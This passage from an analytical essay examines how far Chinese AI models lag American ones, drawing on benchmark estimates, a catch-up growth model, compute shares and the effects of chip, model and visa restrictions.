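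At the end of 2026, Emirati models are respectable but well behind the frontier, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that their comparison of it with much larger systems had exaggerated its performance. K2 Think was built on Qwen, a Chinese model, even though the UAE is an American ally and has American chips. The university based a second version, released in January 2026, on a model it had trained itself. The Technology Innovation Institute has concentrated on small, efficient Falcon models.

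The Emirates has clearly used money to gain a place in AI that its own universities and companies could not have given it. It has not reached the frontier, but this is only weak evidence that a country can't buy its way there, because the Emirates has spent far less on training its own models than the leading American companies have, and has put much of its investment into data centres that serve other people's models. It is also a poor test of whether an autocracy can do without openness, because its researchers have had good access to foreign papers, colleagues and models throughout.

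### Stolen designs and stolen weights

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets involved the machines that train models, not a model itself. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. They covered Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He was founding a company in China at the time, and told investors he could build such a supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The verdict established that he took the documents and meant them to benefit China, but not that anyone could have built such a supercomputer from them.

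There are good reasons to doubt that autocracies can import what they lack. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli asked why countries struggle to copy advanced weapons even when they have stolen the plans. They argue that copying used to be easier. After Britain launched the revolutionary battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, Germany was soon building comparable ships because its shipyards and steelworks could already do most of the work.

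Modern weapons are far more complex. An American fighter of the late 1950s ran on about a thousand lines of software, while the F-35 needs millions. Thousands of parts affect each other in ways that designers discover only through testing, so large teams hold much of the knowledge and it is never written into the plans. A country copying a weapon also needs laboratories, suppliers and factories almost as good as the originator's. Gilli and Gilli's main example is China's J-20 fighter, whose developers had serious trouble with its engines despite years of spying on American aircraft. After years of delay, China has since fitted the J-20 with engines of its own.

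Google's supercomputers are a good example of this. To copy them, Ding's company would have needed factories to make the chips and experienced people to make everything work together, as Soviet engineers did even with IBM's manuals.

Model weights, unlike the plans of a fighter, are the finished product. After Llama leaked in 2023, a Bulgarian programmer had a version running on an ordinary laptop within about a week. Today's largest models need far more equipment, and a thief would have to write or obtain software to run them efficiently. But a competent laboratory with enough chips could do this in much less time than China needed for its engines.

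Gilli and Gilli's argument applies again when the thief wants a better model than the stolen one, because the weights do not come with the team that made them. But a stolen model can do some of that team's work, while a stolen fighter jet can't help engineers design its successor. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's answers and also used Claude to develop its own training systems and study new model designs. A laboratory that relies on Claude for this work can lose access to it, but one that had stolen the weights could keep using the model for research as long as it had chips to run it.

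## Whether a country that borrows can take the lead

A laboratory that stole the best foreign model would match that model's owner only until the owner finished its next one. To lead, the laboratory would have to keep producing advances that nobody else had. China has not yet done this with general-purpose models, and estimates of how close it has come to the lead range from a few weeks behind to most of a year behind.

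### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and works out how long ago an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. The lag averaged 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own technical report put the lag at three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (McGuire, 2026).

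The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers may leak into its training data. Public tests also become too easy, so strong and very strong models both score close to 100%. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one public science test.

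Other measures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7% on one leaderboard and concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

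These percentages are hard to interpret because some leaderboards score models by having people compare two models' answers, and those scores have no natural zero. In July, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1,679 for building web pages and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. That is a 3% lead, but on the usual scale for such rankings it means people would prefer Kimi's page about 57% of the time.

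In 2026, Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than any earlier Chinese model had. The day after its release, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the model's results were very uneven. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, where some American models came close to 90%. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

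The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. The lag was under two months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to everyday coding and office tasks, and about five months on Epoch's index, which accounts for how hard each test is. Another blogger, thezvi, thought the lag was at least four months and probably six, in *On Kimi K3*.

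| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–25 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency | Leading laboratories, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

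These figures measure how long ago American models reached China's current level. The lead can also be measured by how long China will take to match the best American models now. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected users. Based on the trend up to July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February, so public release dates can also make the American lead look shorter than it is.

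### What copying alone can achieve

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published a simple model of how a follower catches up. The leader's level of technology, *T*, grows at a constant rate *g*. The follower's level, *A*, rises by copying, and it rises faster when there is more left to copy:

d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*)

Here φ is how fast the follower absorbs foreign technology. Nelson and Phelps thought it depended on education, and it is close to what Cohen and Levinthal later called absorptive capacity.

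A follower that starts far behind grows very fast. As it gets closer it has less to copy, so it slows down until it is growing at the same rate as the leader. From then on the lag stays the same:

lag = ln(1 + *g*/φ) / *g*

Suppose *g* is 1 per year, which means the leader's level grows about 2.7-fold annually, and φ is 1.2. The lag is then about seven months. If restrictions halve φ, the lag grows to about 12 months. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured φ for AI.

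In this model, a country that only copies can never overtake the leader. If it caught up, *T* − *A* would be zero and it would stop improving, while the leader kept advancing. Faster copying shortens the lag but can't remove it.

If the follower also does original research, which adds growth at a rate *r*, the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*) + *rA*, and the lag settles at ln(1 + (*g* − *r*)/φ) / *g*. The lag disappears when *r* equals *g*. If *r* is larger, the follower overtakes the leader, which can then copy from it.

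Three very different countries can have the same lag. The last column assumes that the follower loses all access to foreign technology but continues its own research as before.

| Follower | Speed of copying (φ) | Growth from its own research (*r*) | Lag with access | Lag a year after access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 1.2 | 0 | 7 months | 19 months |
| Does half its own research | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7 months | 13 months |
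| Does nearly all of it | 0.12 | 0.9 | 7 months | 8 to 9 months |

We can therefore infer very little from a seven-month lag about how much China borrows. Huang would expect China to resemble one of the first two countries and lose a lot of ground if its access to foreign ideas ended. If China is more like the third, export controls on ideas would hardly matter.

Technology doesn't always advance smoothly, and a follower can sometimes overtake the leader when a new approach makes the leader's experience less valuable. Chinese carmakers did this with electric vehicles, having invested much less in petrol engines than German and Japanese companies had. Leading AI laboratories are harder to overtake this way because they can usually run a new method on the chips they already own.

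The institutions that help a country copy technology may be poorly suited to invention. In 2006 Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti argued that a country far from the frontier can do well with large established firms, long relationships between managers and investors, and heavy investment. Having some mediocre managers does little harm, because the methods already exist. Near the frontier, choosing the right people and projects matters far more, so the country needs new firms and has to let bad ones fail. Countries that make this change too late stop catching up, and governments may delay it because the firms that did well under the old arrangements have the money and influence to defend them.

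China seems to have made this change in AI, at least in part. DeepSeek and Moonshot are young firms that compete with Alibaba and with each other. The 2006 theory is about competition and does not make democracy a condition for innovation, although an autocrat may find it easier to protect favoured firms.

### Chinese methods that others adopted

Chinese researchers do more than copy, since foreign developers have adopted several of their methods, starting with the residual connections used in every transformer. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced these in 2015. At the time, adding more layers to a network eventually made it worse, even on its own training examples. In a residual network, each group of layers adds its result to its input, so a group that isn't useful can leave the signal almost unchanged. The team trained a network with 152 layers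 and won that year's best-known image recognition contest. DeepMind later used residual networks in its Go-playing programs.

An American company paid for that work, and He moved to Facebook the following year. A less famous example is more clearly Chinese. A transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, so it needs a way to represent their order. In 2021 Su Jianlin and his colleagues at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, proposed rotating the numbers that represent each word by an angle that depends on its position. When the model compares two words, the result reflects how far apart they are. Google used the method in PaLM and Meta used it in Llama, so the Chinese companies that copied Llama's design were borrowing a method that came from Shenzhen.

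DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method has also spread. It saves memory and compute by comparing answers within a group, whereas earlier methods usually trained a second model to judge them. The French company Mistral used a modified version to train its first reasoning model in 2025. Other Chinese developers and Russia's Sber have adopted DeepSeek's compressed attention. DeepSeek's V4 uses a newer kind of attention to handle a million tokens with a fraction of the compute V3 would need. McGuire, who wants tighter controls on China, accepts that this shows Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace in efficiency.

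This is good evidence of original research, so China is not much like the country in the first row of the table. But most of these methods make models cheaper or easier to train. By scaling01's count, the trend in AI capabilities has changed perhaps twice in the past five years. American companies were first both times, with reasoning models in 2024 and with models that could work as agents on long tasks in late 2025.

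Counting adopted methods may understate either country's contribution. American laboratories now keep much of their work secret, so they may have invented similar methods earlier or may use Chinese ones without saying so.

Publishing also makes it harder for China to turn an invention into a lead, because once DeepSeek has described a better attention mechanism, an American laboratory can use it with far more chips. China's discoveries then help advance the frontier, and China still has to catch up.

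### How much compute could explain

Dan Wang estimates that America has about seven times China's computing capacity, which is close to other estimates. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yam News reports that China has a larger share of the chips, about 18%, but that they are less powerful on average.

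By a rough calculation, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 12 months behind. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If better methods also triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, the leader's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and a sevenfold gap equals about a year of that growth (ln 7 / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.97 years). The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories use those methods as well as American ones do.

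China's actual lag is probably shorter than that, so on these assumptions compute alone could account for it. Censorship may still do harm, since distillation, smuggled chips or very good engineering could be making up for it. The calculation can't separate these effects.

National totals also don't show how each country's chips are divided among its companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that China would be only three to six months behind even with a fifth of America's compute. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put all its compute into one project, that project might have as much as a leading American company, but China would lose the competition between laboratories that has served it well.

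More compute does not guarantee a better model. Google probably has more chips than any other American company, but by July 2026 it had fallen behind several Chinese laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index and was improving more slowly than they were, according to scaling01. It recovered within months, and in October its Gemini 4 Argon tied with one of Anthropic's recent models on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

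Free countries other than America have not reached the frontier either. On Epoch AI's index, the model that Mistral released in May 2025 scored about 135, while DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier, scored about 139. Mistral's researchers are free to criticize the French government, but they had much less money and compute than the leading American labs. If political freedom were the main thing China lacked, we would expect more democracies to be ahead of it.

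To show that autocracy causes the lag, we would need to compare countries with similar compute, talent and money but different amounts of openness. No such pair exists, and America leads in all four.

Politics affects compute indirectly. Washington restricts chip sales to China because it sees the country as a military rival, and it might treat a democratic China differently. Chinese founders' fear of the state may also discourage some investment. Autocracy could therefore be leaving China with fewer chips and slowing its AI research, even if its researchers can think freely enough to do the work.

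The shortage is unlikely to end soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of the fast memory AI chips need as Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing power from each unit of memory. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. The software for Chinese chips is also unreliable and poorly documented, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that developers would keep preferring Western chips for training.

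American companies are also spending far more. Four of them plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, while Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

### What happens as sources close

American developers have been limiting Chinese access to their models. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. The distillation campaigns showed that Chinese laboratories got around such rules. The newer practice of giving the strongest models only to selected users may be harder to get around, because a laboratory can't learn from the answers of a model it can't query.

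Visa limits have less predictable effects. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students with links to institutions it thinks support the Chinese military. In 2025 it threatened to revoke many more student visas and introduced a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas. In the catch-up model, such limits reduce φ because fewer Chinese researchers learn from American colleagues. But they may also raise *r*, since some very good researchers will work in China instead, and reduce *g* by leaving American laboratories with fewer staff.

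The economist Britta Glennon found that after the United States cut the number of skilled-worker visas in 2004, affected multinationals hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. AI companies are unlikely to move frontier research to Beijing, but Chinese companies would readily hire people whom visa limits keep out of America. The limits could therefore help China in the long run, even if they make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from American laboratories.

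AI systems that help with research could matter more than either policy. Claude now leads about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1%, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Each OpenAI researcher uses the equivalent of 5.7 working days of AI agents' time per day, up from half a day. If this speeds up progress, the companies with the best models will improve fastest, because they can use those models before anyone else and have the most chips for testing ideas.

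In the catch-up model this would raise *g*. If *g* doubled from 1 to 2, while φ stayed at 1.2 and the follower did no original research, the lag would eventually fall from about seven months to six. But the leader's level would rise from 1.8 times the follower's to 2.7 times, because each month of lag would contain much more progress. As thezvi wrote of Kimi K3's shorter lag, "the months are denser now". A shorter lag could therefore make China seem to be catching up when its level was falling further behind the leader's.

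It is too early to say how strong this effect is. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, 14 points more than Fable 5 had scored five months earlier. In July, scaling01 had estimated that OpenAI's models were improving by about 14 points a year. But Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work and concluded that the models could not yet replace the staff.

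Followers can also use AI for research. Kimi K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, which is very useful to a laboratory with few chips. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A Chinese laboratory that relied on open-weight models would therefore have a good AI model for research, but usually not the best one.

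The latest evidence suggests that the gap is widening. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, ABC News reports. On 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Fable 5.2, whereas the gap had been 12 points a little over a month earlier. Chinese models had also lost much of their price advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost about five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and scored 15 points lower.

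Huxiu also mentions a gap of only four points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its test. The new version gives more weight to private questions and complicated tasks, on which Chinese models do worse. Some of the apparent decline since January therefore comes from measuring an existing gap more accurately. The change from 12 points to 18 is more worrying for China, though it covers only a few weeks in which American companies released several models.

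Comparisons over a longer period are more favourable to China. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the best open models are mostly Chinese. Judgements of the gap depend heavily on who has just released a model. In July 2026 many people thought the American lead was almost over, but by late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a lag of up to nine months.

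Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that China would match American models that year. By December, the best American model scored about 154 on Epoch's index and the best Chinese ones about 145. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but changed his mind over the past year, partly because the gap in compute kept growing.

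The trend that scaling01 calculated in July projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview between the end of December 2026 and the middle of June 2027. If they arrive on time, the new restrictions have not yet done much damage. If they are very late, something has slowed them down, but it will be difficult to tell what, because the limits on chips, models and travel have all tightened within about a year.
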